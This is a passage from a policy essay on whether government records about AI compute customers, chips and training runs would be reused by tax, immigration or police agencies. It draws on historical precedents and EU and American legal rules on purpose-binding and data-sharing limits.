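The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the president is treating ordinary civil society as an enemy. FIRE, a free-speech group with a different political starting point, raises the same concern. Its *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* describes an internal IRS memo, first reported by The New York Times, about tax investigators' work on a task force under NSPM-7. The investigators had at least four criminal investigations open, had referred tax-exempt groups for audit, and were reviewing the subpoenaed financial records of people arrested at immigration protests. FIRE accepts that some of these cases may involve real crimes.

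The IRS has lent 13 employees, ten of them agents, to an FBI centre for NSPM-7, according to records obtained by the watchdog group American Oversight and reported in Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*. The outlet says that, as far as it knows, the IRS has not yet tried to revoke any charity's status for political reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the campaign would continue, and Sanneh (2026), in *Bessent doubles down on 'antifa' crackdown, with stakes for banks*, expects this to make banks more wary of politically sensitive charities. A charity could then lose its bank account without any official accusing it of a crime.

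Investigators may also be turning to the 2001 provision for querying thousands of banks at once. They must attest that the person is reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. Government disclosures in cases against opponents of immigration raids have raised concern that agents are using the provision on political opponents, according to NPR's *How the White House is targeting the left using a post-9/11 playbook* (2026). NPR also found that the number of requests had grown substantially over five years, but most of that period came before the memorandum. FinCEN's latest annual figures end on 30 September 2025, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, so they can't show whether requests rose afterward.

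NSPM-7 comes closer to political targeting than the searches of 2021 because a president wrote beliefs into the instructions. Investigators still need a crime to bring a case. In June 2026 the Justice Department charged 15 Minnesota activists with conspiring to impede immigration officers. The activists' supporters call the charge political, while prosecutors say it concerns coordinated obstruction (International Business Times UK's *What Is Trump's NSPM-7 Memo and How Does It Target 'Anti-Capitalism'*). Whether this is targeting depends partly on how officials treat violent groups on the right. NPR reports that when the FBI's deputy director was asked at a recent hearing which groups the bureau had reclassified as terrorist, the deputy director readily named antifa but declined to name any right-wing group.

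### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

One American dispute involved records closely resembling a chip register. Cryptocurrency miners run warehouses of specialised chips, competing to solve numerical puzzles that earn new coins. The chips differ from AI chips, but the warehouses look like AI data centres from outside and use electricity on the same scale. At the start of February 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics office, began a compulsory survey of 82 mining companies, asking where their sites were, how many machines they ran and how much power they used.

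EIA had a plausible reason for the questionnaire. It estimated that cryptocurrency mining consumed between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, a range too wide to be of much use to grid planners. Federal agencies normally have to invite public comment before they impose a questionnaire, but EIA obtained emergency approval, arguing that a rising bitcoin price and cold weather could strain the grid before the normal process finished.

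Many miners saw a political motive in the survey. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats had asked in 2022 for compulsory reporting of miners' energy use, and in 2023 the Biden administration had proposed a tax that would rise to 30 percent of the cost of their electricity. The government could have used the survey's data on locations and consumption to work out whom to tax and how much. Data collected purely for grid planning could be used the same way, so the possibility doesn't prove that anyone intended a hostile policy.

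The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on 22 February. A federal judge in Waco, Texas, stopped the survey the next day, mainly because he thought EIA would probably fail to show a real emergency. He did not find that the survey was politically motivated. Within about a week EIA agreed to withdraw the survey, destroy the answers it had already received, and follow the ordinary procedure if it tried again.

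Nobody learned what officials would have done with the miners' answers, so the case is evidence of distrust more than of misuse. The remedy worked unusually well, because the miners got their data deleted and the customers of Sacramento's electricity company did not. But the miners won on procedure, and an agency that had waited for comments could have demanded the same information. EIA generally has to give company data to other federal agencies that request them for official use, unless it promises to use the answers only for statistics.

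### Which compute customers the records would expose

Compute records would mostly expose customers whose work is not already public, since officials can find Google or OpenAI without a register. How much the records would expose depends on the monitoring rule.

The 2024 proposed cloud rule had no minimum size, so it would have covered the most vulnerable foreign customers. For example, a group of exiled journalists in Warsaw might rent one American server to transcribe interviews. The provider's file would identify them, and its dated log-in records would show roughly where the staff live and when they travel. The American government may have no interest in pursuing them, but their home government could describe them as criminals and request the file through police cooperation.

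An American campaign group could have lost its exemption because one foreign director had substantial control over it. NSPM-7 also directs terrorism investigators to examine non-governmental organisations with close ties to foreign foundations or "influence networks" that break foreign-agent or money-laundering laws while funding groups that encourage domestic terrorism. An investigator examining such an organisation would find its foreign connections already recorded in the cloud provider's file.

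Small laboratories and university researchers would be safer under a monitoring rule with a high compute threshold. A research group that rents eight H100s for two weeks can perform at most about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the EU's notification threshold. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that monitoring concentrate on the few developers at the frontier, which is easier and less harmful than monitoring start-ups and academics. They favour monitoring through the chips themselves, but warn that governments could use a careless design to extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

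The remote-access rule gives less protection than its 12 million TPP threshold suggests. Data centres have to look into the owners of small customers too, so a ten-person laboratory in Toronto with a Chinese investor will probably face more questions than a similar laboratory without one. An employee with 500 customers to clear in a week might also save time by focusing on those with Chinese names, which would be selection by ancestry even though nobody had ordered it.

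Run logs reveal little about a customer's politics because they don't show what a job is for, but customer checks could reveal much more. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says a full KYC check would establish a customer's key personnel and stated purpose, among other things. Even one sentence about a project's purpose could reveal the customer's politics to a hostile official. Safety officials have a good reason to ask for the purpose, since a mismatch between it and the job is a useful warning, but they need it only for very large jobs.

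An official who had already chosen a target could also use a mistaken flag from monitoring software to justify asking for the rest of the file. Classifiers that separate AI training from other work have reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, Ansari reports, though researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who disguise their jobs. If one in a hundred jobs were AI training and the software were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, only about one flag in six would be correct.

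### Leverage over the companies that hold the records

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, treats the episode as part of a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

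The episode shows that Commerce can stop a leading company from offering its main products for nearly three weeks, under a statute that exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. It does not prove a political motive. It is also not evidence that officials misused monitoring records, because the monthly chip reports did not begin until November, Congress has not created the chip register, and nobody needed a customer file to find out which models Anthropic sold.

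This leverage matters for records because the same department licenses the chips that compute providers want to install abroad. Bank of America answered an FBI email without insisting on a subpoena, even though the FBI doesn't license banks. A cloud company waiting for permission to send 5,000 chips to Johor would have a stronger reason to cooperate if a Commerce official called and informally asked who was behind an account. The Stored Communications Act would normally forbid the company to answer without legal process, but the customer might never find out that it had answered.

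## The argument that compute records will be repurposed, premise by premise

Critics of compute monitoring can build a general argument from cases like these. It starts with four premises.

1. Records of cloud customers, chips and computing jobs are useful to people who have no part in overseeing compute.
2. The law lets the records reach those people.
3. Once the records exist, each further use costs little.
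4. The customers affected seldom learn of a new use, so they can't object to it.

If all four are true, reuse is likely. One more premise gives safety officials a reason of their own to worry about this:

5. Companies that expect reuse will report less, split their jobs or move elsewhere.

Reuse would then harm the oversight for which governments created the records.

Either conclusion could be true without the other. Officials might reuse the records for years without any customer changing its behaviour, and customers might avoid a monitoring scheme because of a rumour about reuse that never happens. The case that reuse is likely is fairly good, at least for records held by a government department. The case that reuse would damage oversight is weaker, because nearly all the measurements concern families rather than companies.

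### What coarse records are worth

Today's compute records are coarse, and hardly any of the tax, fraud or copyright claims against the invented developer Larkfield could succeed on them alone. But a coarse record is often enough for investigators to decide whom to look at.

The cloud rule proposed in 2024 would also have produced more detailed records. According to Allison and Triolo, reports on foreigners' large training runs would have included the expected amount of compute, the planned start and finish dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. Privacy regulators and lawyers for people whose data had leaked would want the list of breaches.

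Competitors would want the rest of the information in compute records. A rival who learned how much compute a model took would know roughly what it would cost to match it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but they accept that leading developers increasingly keep such details secret, sometimes from most of their own staff.

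Monitoring may also have to cover more customers over time. AI developers can improve results by using more compute when a model runs, as well as when they train it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers monitoring this at the cloud level, but doubts that doing so on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. A government that tried it would collect records on ordinary business users of AI, who far outnumber the companies that train large models.

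### What monitoring adds to a subpoena

The export statute lets Commerce share records case by case, and nothing in the American compute rules stops investigators from using older powers to demand them. A sceptic could still doubt that monitoring makes much difference, since providers already keep most of the same information for billing and investigators can already demand it. For example, a five-year retention rule adds nothing if a provider already keeps its invoices for seven years.

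A lawyer has made a similar point about Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Immigrants were afraid that enrolling would expose them to deportation. In WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* (2026), Andrew Cohen of Health Law Advocates in Massachusetts says the government probably already has enrolled people's details, so staying enrolled may add no risk, though he warns that this isn't true for everybody. His reasoning doesn't apply to people still deciding whether to enrol. Similarly, a company that has rented from one provider for ten years loses little when its file is copied under a new rule, while a company choosing its first provider can still avoid having a file.

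An investigator using a subpoena has to know which provider to ask, and usually needs a name or an account. A central register or connected database of monitoring records lets the investigator search every company at once, as hundreds of agencies already do with bank reports. The added exposure is therefore small for suspects investigators have already identified, but much larger for customers nobody suspects yet.

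### Cheap searches and the case for reuse

Suppose that companies and Commerce together spend $40 million a year collecting and checking compute records, and that another agency can search them for $200 of an analyst's time. No tax office would spend $40 million to catch a few data centres that understate their equipment, but it might well spend $200 checking each one.

Sharing takes staff and working computers, and the agency that holds the records may lack both. Dean Ball, a policy researcher and critic of centralised AI regulation, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Congress has not given BIS, the export-control office, enough money to enforce the chip controls properly, and that the bureau relies on outdated computer systems. Such an office would struggle to send the IRS a clean file every quarter. But the IRS could pay to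 connect the two agencies' systems, and an agency short of analysts might welcome a partner that offered some in return for access.

Reuse takes little effort, which is also the best argument in its favour. A detective might find that a gang holding hospitals' computers to ransom rented its servers from a cloud company, and that Commerce already has the customer file. Making the detective spend weeks getting the same file from the company would protect no innocent person, and the hospitals' computers would stay locked in the meantime. Few people would defend a rule that made one official withhold evidence of a serious crime from another.

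Sharing records could also benefit companies. A cloud company with a data hall in Johor may have to describe the same chips to the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry, and the tax authorities of two countries. One shared report would save it work and leave fewer copies that could be stolen.

The case for reuse is strong for serious crimes with a named suspect, and for duplicate reports, where a government could ask companies whether they want to file once. It is weaker for routine searches of everybody's records, because each search brings less benefit and many more innocent customers are involved. It also assumes that the records stay as good as they are. If customers respond to sharing by disclosing less, police and safety officials both lose evidence.

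### Customers with lawyers

Large compute customers are better able to object than phone subscribers, most of whom never knew who was reading their records. These customers are companies with lawyers and lobbyists, and they have already won some fights. Allison and Triolo report that after President Trump ordered identity checks for cloud customers in January 2021, attempts to write the rules stalled early in the Biden administration amid industry pushback. Foreign customers can also turn to their own governments. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere.

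Organised opposition has also defeated a monitoring chip. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which was built to let government agencies listen to voice calls once they had established their authority. O'Gara and colleagues write that critics objected to its effect on privacy and to technical weaknesses that could cause leaks. Manufacturers never widely adopted the chip.

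In each of these fights, opponents had a published plan to oppose. A transfer of chip reports from Commerce to the IRS has no comment period, and customers can't contest a transfer they haven't heard of. The companies with the most lobbyists are the providers, which care a great deal about the cost of reporting and perhaps less about what happens to a customer's file afterwards. The premise that customers seldom find out is therefore sound for individual transfers but mostly wrong for new rules. If so, officials who want to avoid a fight will prefer an existing clause to a new one.

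O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips should disclose information only with the knowledge and consent of their owner or operator. This would end secret collection from the data centre, but it wouldn't necessarily help Larkfield, which neither owns nor operates the chips it rents.

### A biased sample of precedents

Even if the first four premises are true, "likely" is a claim about how often records are repurposed, and the known cases are a poor guide to that. Scholars and journalists write about record systems that acquired surprising new uses, but rarely about those that kept their original use.

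If scholars mostly study record systems that were reused, the literature can greatly overstate how common reuse is. Suppose governments run 100 record systems, and 20 of them acquire an important new use. If scholars study 15 of those 20 and only two of the other 80, then 15 of the 17 studies, or 88 percent, will describe reuse, although the true rate is 20 percent.

Phone and bank records are better evidence than a random collection of scandals because they resemble compute records in who keeps them and why. Some of the cases are evidence against the argument. Reviewers generally found that the US Treasury kept to its agreement on European payment data, and Britain shortened its list of permitted uses for phone records. But the argument doesn't depend on counting cases alone, because its four premises also explain why reuse would happen. A better estimate would start with every reporting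 duty that a legislature created in a given year and follow each one for a few decades. It is reasonable to expect some reuse of compute records under the present American rules, but without such a count nobody can quantify it well.

### What families did when records moved

The best measurements of the harm come from Secure Communities, an American immigration programme that reused fingerprint records. Local police normally send the fingerprints of people they book into jail to the FBI. Under the programme, the Department of Homeland Security also received them and could check whether each person was liable to deportation. The government introduced the programme county by county between October 2008 and January 2013, so researchers could compare counties that had joined with counties that had not.

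Alsan and Yang (2018), in *Fear and the Safety Net*, studied Hispanic households headed by American citizens, whom the government can't deport. Their triple-difference design measured how the gap between Hispanic households and black and white households in the same county changed after the county joined, relative to counties that hadn't yet joined. Their main sample was households whose head had not finished high school.

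After a county joined, the share of Hispanic households receiving food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 21 percent. The share receiving Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 1.6 points, or about 30 percent. Households that already knew how to claim also dropped out, so a lack of information doesn't explain the result. The drop was largest where more households included non-citizens, and the most plausible explanation is that citizens feared exposing a relative. The 2024 journal version (Alsan and Yang) reaches the same conclusion.

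Secure Communities shared fingerprints with immigration officers, and people became wary of applying for food stamps, although the programme didn't share those applications. In sanctuary cities, which didn't consistently hold people for immigration officers, the programme had almost no detectable effect. This suggests that families noticed when local officials refused to cooperate, which is encouraging for anyone designing safeguards.

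The same programme made Hispanic victims less willing to report crimes to the police. NBER's *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics* (2024) summarises a study by Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst, who used a national survey of crime victimisation and reporting. Hispanic victims became 30 percent less likely to report a crime, and the rate at which Hispanic people became victims rose by 16 percent, or about 1.3 million extra crimes in two years, mostly against property. Neither rate changed for other groups. In the plotted data, most of the gap in reporting had closed after two years, so the effect may not be permanent.

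*Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on Secure Communities, estimates that a 10 percent fall in reporting raises offending by 7.9 percent. Of these findings, this one comes closest to the claim that reuse harms the purpose of the records, because the government had promoted the programme as a way to improve public safety.

The police could not see the harm in their own figures because crime rose while the share of crimes reported fell, leaving the number of reports unchanged. A compute regulator that counted reports could miss a similar problem. If the number of large training jobs doubled and companies concealed half of them, the regulator would receive as many reports as before.

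More recent evidence from California is weaker. *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California* (Ong, Luebeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that enrolment in Medi-Cal, the state's version of Medicaid, fell in the second half of 2025 by 4.8 percent in a group of mostly undocumented adults and by 2.3 percent among other adults. Enrolment in the first group fell by about 70,000 people. The researchers attribute roughly 33,400 of these losses to the general trend and at most 13,700 to arrests. Fear might explain the remaining 22,900, about a third of the total.

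The fall in enrolment may also have had other causes. In May 2025 the governor proposed a freeze on new enrolment for undocumented adults, and rising wages may have made some people ineligible. Arrests had also more than tripled, so even if fear was the cause, people may have feared the agents on the street more than data sharing. Enrolment had started to fall months before November, when the federal government announced that it would give immigration officers Medicaid enrollees' locations and phone numbers (KFF's *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families’ Fears* (2025)).

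People can stay afraid of a policy after it ends. A rule from the first Trump administration let officials count the use of Medicaid, food assistance and housing assistance against some immigrants. Courts blocked the rule and President Biden withdrew it, but according to KFF Health News some families continued to avoid the programmes. Similarly, if a government stopped sharing compute records, customers might not believe for years that it had stopped.

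### Whether companies would do the same

A company facing an audit has much less at stake than a family facing the deportation of a relative. It can also pay somebody to read the rule, so rumours should affect it less. The studies also concern voluntary acts such as claiming food stamps, whereas a chip seller that skips its monthly report breaks the law. The premise that companies will report less is therefore rather weak for facts they must report, such as the number of chips delivered.

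The argument is stronger where officials depend on customers to be candid. Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to rely on their customers for sensitive details, such as how they test a model for dangerous behaviour and whether anyone has broken into their systems. A customer who thought the answers might reach a regulator or a plaintiff would probably have a lawyer draft them and keep them short.

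The nearest thing to a test on companies came when the protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, after Congress failed to renew them (Mayer Brown, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025). The Act encouraged American companies to tell the government and one another about hacking attempts. It protected them from lawsuits over the sharing, kept the information out of freedom-of-information releases, and limited regulators' use of it.

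Two weeks later, industry sources told Axios that companies were sharing threat information more slowly because legal teams were joining the discussions (*Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025)). About a month after the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, said that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025)). Congress revived the law on 12 November, at first only until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025)).

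Both accounts could be true, since companies may have sent the same information more slowly. Both sources also had a stake in their answers, because companies wanted the protections back and the agency wanted to look trustworthy. Neither gave figures, and the gap lasted only six weeks. Several protections expired at once, so nobody could tell how much the limit on regulators mattered by itself. The episode rules out a sudden collapse in sharing but little else.

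Customers might instead move elsewhere, though they have few options for the largest jobs. Allison and Triolo wrote in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the market for rented computing infrastructure, and a developer that needs 50,000 of the best chips in one building will find them only at a company subject to American export rules. Smaller customers have more choice because they can buy their own chips or rent from Huawei or Alibaba. Sastry and colleagues expect customers to try to evade controls, especially if the controls severely affect their privacy.

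Splitting a job across providers is easier than moving. Ansari points out that each provider sees only its own customers' use, that billing records don't cover chips a company runs itself, and that software that recognises AI training becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work across providers.

Reuse could damage oversight even if every customer stayed. Suppose that five of 1,000 large customers split their jobs to hide dangerous training. An inspector who investigates split jobs has only those five companies to check. Now suppose the tax office starts using the same logs, and 45 more customers split their jobs to hide their spending from it. The inspector has to investigate 50 companies to find the same five, because most of those splitting jobs are now hiding spending rather than dangerous training. Nobody has measured whether customers would do this, but tax would give them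 a reason unrelated to safety.

### What the advocates concede and what Ball adds

People who favour compute monitoring acknowledge these risks. Sastry and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword" that a government could use to infringe civil liberties or "entrench authoritarian regimes". They concede that reports from cloud providers could reveal sensitive information about people and companies, that a central store of this information would attract thieves, and that powerful companies might try to use the state's new powers for their own ends.

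Sastry and colleagues' main defence is that most of the monitoring they discuss is aimed at companies that develop models, not at consumers. They estimate that renting enough compute to train a model with 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million in early 2024, which puts individuals, university laboratories and start-ups far below the threshold. They cite President Biden's AI order, which directed Commerce to require identity checks at about that level. But Commerce's draft rule combined the AI order with Trump's 2021 order on hacking, and its identity checks covered every foreign customer, including one with a free trial. The defence holds for the scheme that Sastry and colleagues describe, but officials had already proposed a much wider one.

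Sastry and colleagues also recommend legal safeguards: limits on what regulators may ask for, court review, inspectors general, public reports and a yearly reassessment of thresholds. They don't include a ban on passing the records to other agencies. A ban might be unnecessary if engineers can securely build one of their technical suggestions, a chip that sends the regulator a single bit showing only whether a job complied with the rules. That bit would be almost useless to a tax inspector.

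O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI developers who fear leaks may resist monitoring, or rush to stay ahead of competitors who might learn their secrets, which would make the race less safe. They also worry about surveillance, but note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, and consider it unclear how much chip monitoring would add. That is reasonable about repression in general, but less reassuring for the exiled journalists in Warsaw, whose cloud account may be the only thing their home government hasn't yet found.

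Ball starts from many of the same risks but reaches a different conclusion. He accepts that export controls on chips have worked reasonably well against China, but thinks compute is the wrong basis for governing AI at home. His sharpest objection is to chips that inspect the computations running on them. He calls such a mechanism a security hole that the government would force into every advanced chip, and at worst a means of watching all AI computing. He points to the Chinese hackers who got into American phone networks partly through wiretap systems that the law required. He also expects some users to move to an underground market of consumer hardware. His objection to inspecting computations doesn't apply to customer files or monthly chip reports, which contain no computations.

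Ball's argument about trust does apply to them. He writes that governing the most advanced AI will require companies to share commercially sensitive information, and that those companies need to trust that neither the AI regulator nor "an adjacent government regulator that could obtain access" will use it against them. He thinks a neutral private body is better placed to earn that trust. Under his plan, the government would authorise and oversee several such bodies, and developers who joined one would get protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models.

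If a private body held the records, they would stay out of government databases, so Commerce would have nothing to share case by case and no analyst could search every company's file at once. But a prosecutor, or a newspaper suing for copyright infringement, could still subpoena the private body, as they can subpoena a cloud company today, and would find in one place what several developers had each told it in confidence.

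## Purpose-binding rules and the parts they need

Ball's plan would change who holds compute records more than what others can do with them. A purpose-binding rule limits how a record can be used, no matter who has a copy.

A purpose-binding rule can be one sentence long. Law Insider's *Professional secrecy* reproduces one from the competition rules of the European Economic Area (the EU and three of its neighbours), which says that information officials collect in an investigation "shall be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired". That sentence leaves much unspecified, and a workable rule needs about eight parts.

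| Part | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | What the holder may do with the record | Export investigators can show it to immigration colleagues in the same department |
| Limit on transfer | Who else may have a copy | The next agency receives it without the conditions |
| Bar on use as evidence | Whether anyone may rely on it in an unrelated case | Officials gain by breaking the limit on use, because their case still succeeds |
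| Position on derivative use | Whether it may serve as a lead | Investigators read it, then collect the same facts again by subpoena |
| Deletion date | When the holder must destroy it | A later legislature or court can open years of old files |
| Notice | When the people affected learn of a new use | Nobody objects, because nobody knows |
| Logged access and outside audit | Who searched, when and why | Misuse leaves no trace |
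| Penalties and a right to sue | What a breach costs | Compliance depends on officials' goodwill |

If a statute only limits how records may be used, an export official who emails Larkfield's customer file to the IRS has broken the law, but Larkfield won't hear about it, the IRS can still rely on the file, and nobody can sue. Barring the file as evidence would remove much of the IRS's reason to want it, but an auditor could still use it to decide where to look.

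The stated purpose also has to exclude some uses. American exporters, including chip sellers, already file the details of their shipments electronically. *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, reserves these filings "solely for official purposes as authorized by the Secretary of Commerce". The Census Bureau uses them for statistics, while the State Department, immigration officers and customs officers use them for export control. Because the Secretary decides what counts as an official purpose, the clause rules out very little. Even if the chip register had a strict rule, similar information in the export filings would still be under this loose one.

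Trade law can be stricter. *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) controls trade in goods that could be used for executions or torture. Officials may use information they receive under the regulation only for the purpose for which they requested it, subject to the law on public access to documents. *Article 18 professional secrecy* (ESMA), from the EU's rules on reporting securities transactions, is looser. An authority that receives confidential information may use it for other non-commercial purposes if the authority that supplied it consents, without asking the company.

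### EU competition law

The European Commission can make companies it suspects of price-fixing hand over contracts, emails and prices, and it shares much of this with national authorities. EU competition law is therefore the best existing model for compute records, which also contain company secrets and can also interest several authorities at once. Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since May 2004, limits the use of information to the purpose "for which it was acquired", with exceptions for exchanges between competition authorities and for cooperation with national courts. The main rulings concern its 1962 predecessor, which had nearly the same wording.

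Commission inspectors searched the offices of the chemical company Dow Benelux on 20 and 21 January 1987, in an investigation of suspected cartels in plastics. Dow objected that the Commission had acted on information from an earlier inspection with a different subject. The European Court of Justice (now called the CJEU) held in *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989) that the Commission may not use what it finds for a purpose other than the one in its inspection order. But if inspectors happen to find signs of a different cartel, the Commission may open a new inquiry to check them.

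Dow had also asked the European Court of Justice in October 1987 to stop the Commission from using the seized documents until the judges decided the case. The court's president refused, reasoning that if the inspection turned out to be unlawful, the Commission would be unable to use the documents against Dow anyway. The bar on evidence therefore protects a company even after officials have read its files.

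The Spanish banks case concerned a transfer of information between authorities. Spain's competition directorate accused a banking association and seven banks of breaking a 1963 Spanish law through their charges and commissions. The banks replied that the accusation was based on information they had given the Commission, partly in answers to compulsory questions and partly in a form filed in March 1988 to obtain its clearance. The Commission had to send copies of such documents to national authorities. The Spanish government argued that its officials could use the copies because Spain's competition rules had the same aim as those the Commission enforced.

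The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992). National authorities may not use the information as evidence or share it with anyone else, including other national authorities. The court explained that professional secrecy forbids publication and also prevents an authority that lawfully holds information from using it for another purpose, unless a law expressly allows that use.

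The judges also protected the voluntary form because national penalties based on it would have upset a bargain. A company that reported an agreement to the Commission took a risk, and in return it got immunity from fines for what it did after reporting. A compute regulator that wants candid answers about security breaches or dangerous test results would be offering customers a similar bargain.

However, the court said officials did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about what they had read. A national authority may open its own case because of the information, as long as it then proves the facts with evidence obtained under national law. The banks did not accept that this protected them enough. According to a tribunal document published by the competition authority CNMC, Banco Popular asked in the later Spanish proceedings for the whole case to be annulled, invoking the American doctrine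 of the "fruit of the poisonous tree". Under that doctrine, evidence that investigators find through an unlawful step is inadmissible.

American law on compelled testimony takes the stricter position the bank wanted. When a witness testifies under immunity, prosecutors who later charge that witness must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). The rule can make convictions very hard to sustain. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, gave immunised testimony to Congress on national television. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990, partly because trial witnesses might have drawn on that testimony, and the prosecutor dropped the case a year later.

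The European position, which allows a record to be used as a lead, works reasonably well between competition authorities, because most of their work is proving a cartel, and a lead doesn't prove one. It would protect compute customers much less from tax or immigration officers. These officers' main difficulty is often knowing whom to investigate, and once they know, they can demand the rest of the evidence. Using a record as a lead would therefore give them most of its value.

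Competition law also gives companies a form of notice. SEP, a Dutch electricity company, did not want the Commission to pass its gas contract with Norway's Statoil to Dutch officials, because the Dutch state had an interest in a competing gas supplier. The European Court of Justice, in *Case C-36/92 P* (1994), accepted that the duty of secrecy might not be enough, since officials who had read the contract could hardly ignore it when they made policy for that supplier. If a company objects that a document contains business secrets, the Commission must give a reasoned decision before passing it on, and the company can challenge that decision in court.

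Two other rulings show the limits of this protection. In *Case T-353/94* (1996), the Court of First Instance held that the Commission had no duty to stop companies involved in one of its cases from producing its documents in national lawsuits, although business secrets still needed protection. The Commission also faces fewer restrictions on using other agencies' information than on releasing its own. Mondaq's *Commission can use cartel intel from agencies* explains that the Commission fined the fruit company Pacific Fruit in 2011 for a banana cartel using papers that Italian tax inspectors had found at an employee's home and office. The court saw no general rule against this and left the lawfulness of the transfer to Italian law. A limit on compute records therefore has to bind the agency that releases them, because the recipient's own rules may allow almost any use.

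Article 28 sets no deletion date and does not require a log of who read a file. A log is not essential in competition law, partly because a company may inspect the Commission's evidence before it is fined. A cloud customer whose file goes to another agency usually has no such opportunity.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates the largest online platforms. Article 36, as reproduced in Prighter's *Professional secrecy*, restricts information to the purposes of the Act but names further uses for two types of record. Officials may also use platforms' reports on planned takeovers to enforce the merger rules, and their reports on consumer profiling to enforce data protection law. A legislature can thus plan for sensible second uses of particular records without allowing reuse of the rest.

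### Lorry tolls and contact tracing

Germany has charged lorries by distance on its motorways since January 2005, using satellite devices in the cabs and cameras on gantries. The system could trace much of the country's freight traffic. After a local court let investigators obtain toll data in 2003, while the system was still in preparation, parliament amended the toll law to bar anyone from transferring, using or seizing the data under any other law. The toll law also sets deletion deadlines and requires the operator to delete camera images at once if a vehicle turns out not to owe the toll.

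The interior minister was already asking for police access to the toll data by the end of 2005. The strongest argument for access came later, when a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways between 2008 and 2013 and seriously injured a woman. The federal police could not use the toll data to find out which lorries had been near the shootings, so they set up their own number-plate readers on several motorways. They caught him in June 2013, but only after recording the plates of large numbers of other drivers. Parliament kept the ban on police use of the toll data. However, a limit on one database doesn't stop officials from building another, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

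In June 2020 the minister responsible for TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing app, promised that officials would use its data only for contact tracing, but no specific law backed the promise. In January 2021, when more than three quarters of residents were using the app, another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under their ordinary powers in criminal cases. The police had already tried once, in a murder investigation, but the suspect did not have the app.

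After the protests, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law protected people better than the old rules, which allowed police to use the data in any criminal investigation, but it still fell short of the promise. When the government closed the programme in 2023, it deleted the data, except for what the police had obtained in the murder case.

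Australia passed its law within three weeks of launching its app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020. The law made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for anything except contact tracing and a few listed purposes, such as enforcing the law itself. It overrode older powers to demand information, which Australian councils had used to get phone records. The privacy commissioner supervised the scheme and could hear complaints. Australia's intelligence watchdog reported that agencies had picked up some app data while collecting other information, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

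But the federal law covered only COVIDSafe, and the states ran their own check-in systems, for which people scanned codes at shops and restaurants. Police in Western Australia obtained check-in data for at least two investigations, including one into the murder of a former motorcycle-gang leader. The state's premier asked them to stop, but they declined because the law allowed it, and the state parliament banned the practice in June 2021. A similar gap would appear if Congress protected the chip register by name and left the monthly chip reports under the export statute.

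From November 2020, Germany's infection protection law barred any use of visitors' contact details except for tracing infections. Officials broke this rule a year later, after a man died following a fall at a restaurant in Mainz. Police wanted witnesses, so the local health office pretended there had been an infection and obtained the details of 21 guests from the Luca check-in app. The app released data only if both the health office and the restaurant agreed, and both did. Prosecutors apologised when journalists uncovered the case in January 2022. A prompt notice telling the 21 guests who had requested their data, and why, would have exposed the misuse sooner.

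### What the compute texts lack

The American compute texts have few of the eight parts. The table uses the June 2026 wording of the Chip Security Act and the provisions of the export statute that the Act incorporates.

| Part | 2024 proposed cloud rule | June chip text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | None for officials | None once another agency has the record |
| Limit on transfer | Providers may share where "lawful" | Compulsory exchange between export enforcers; case by case for others |
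| Bar on use as evidence | None | None for companies |
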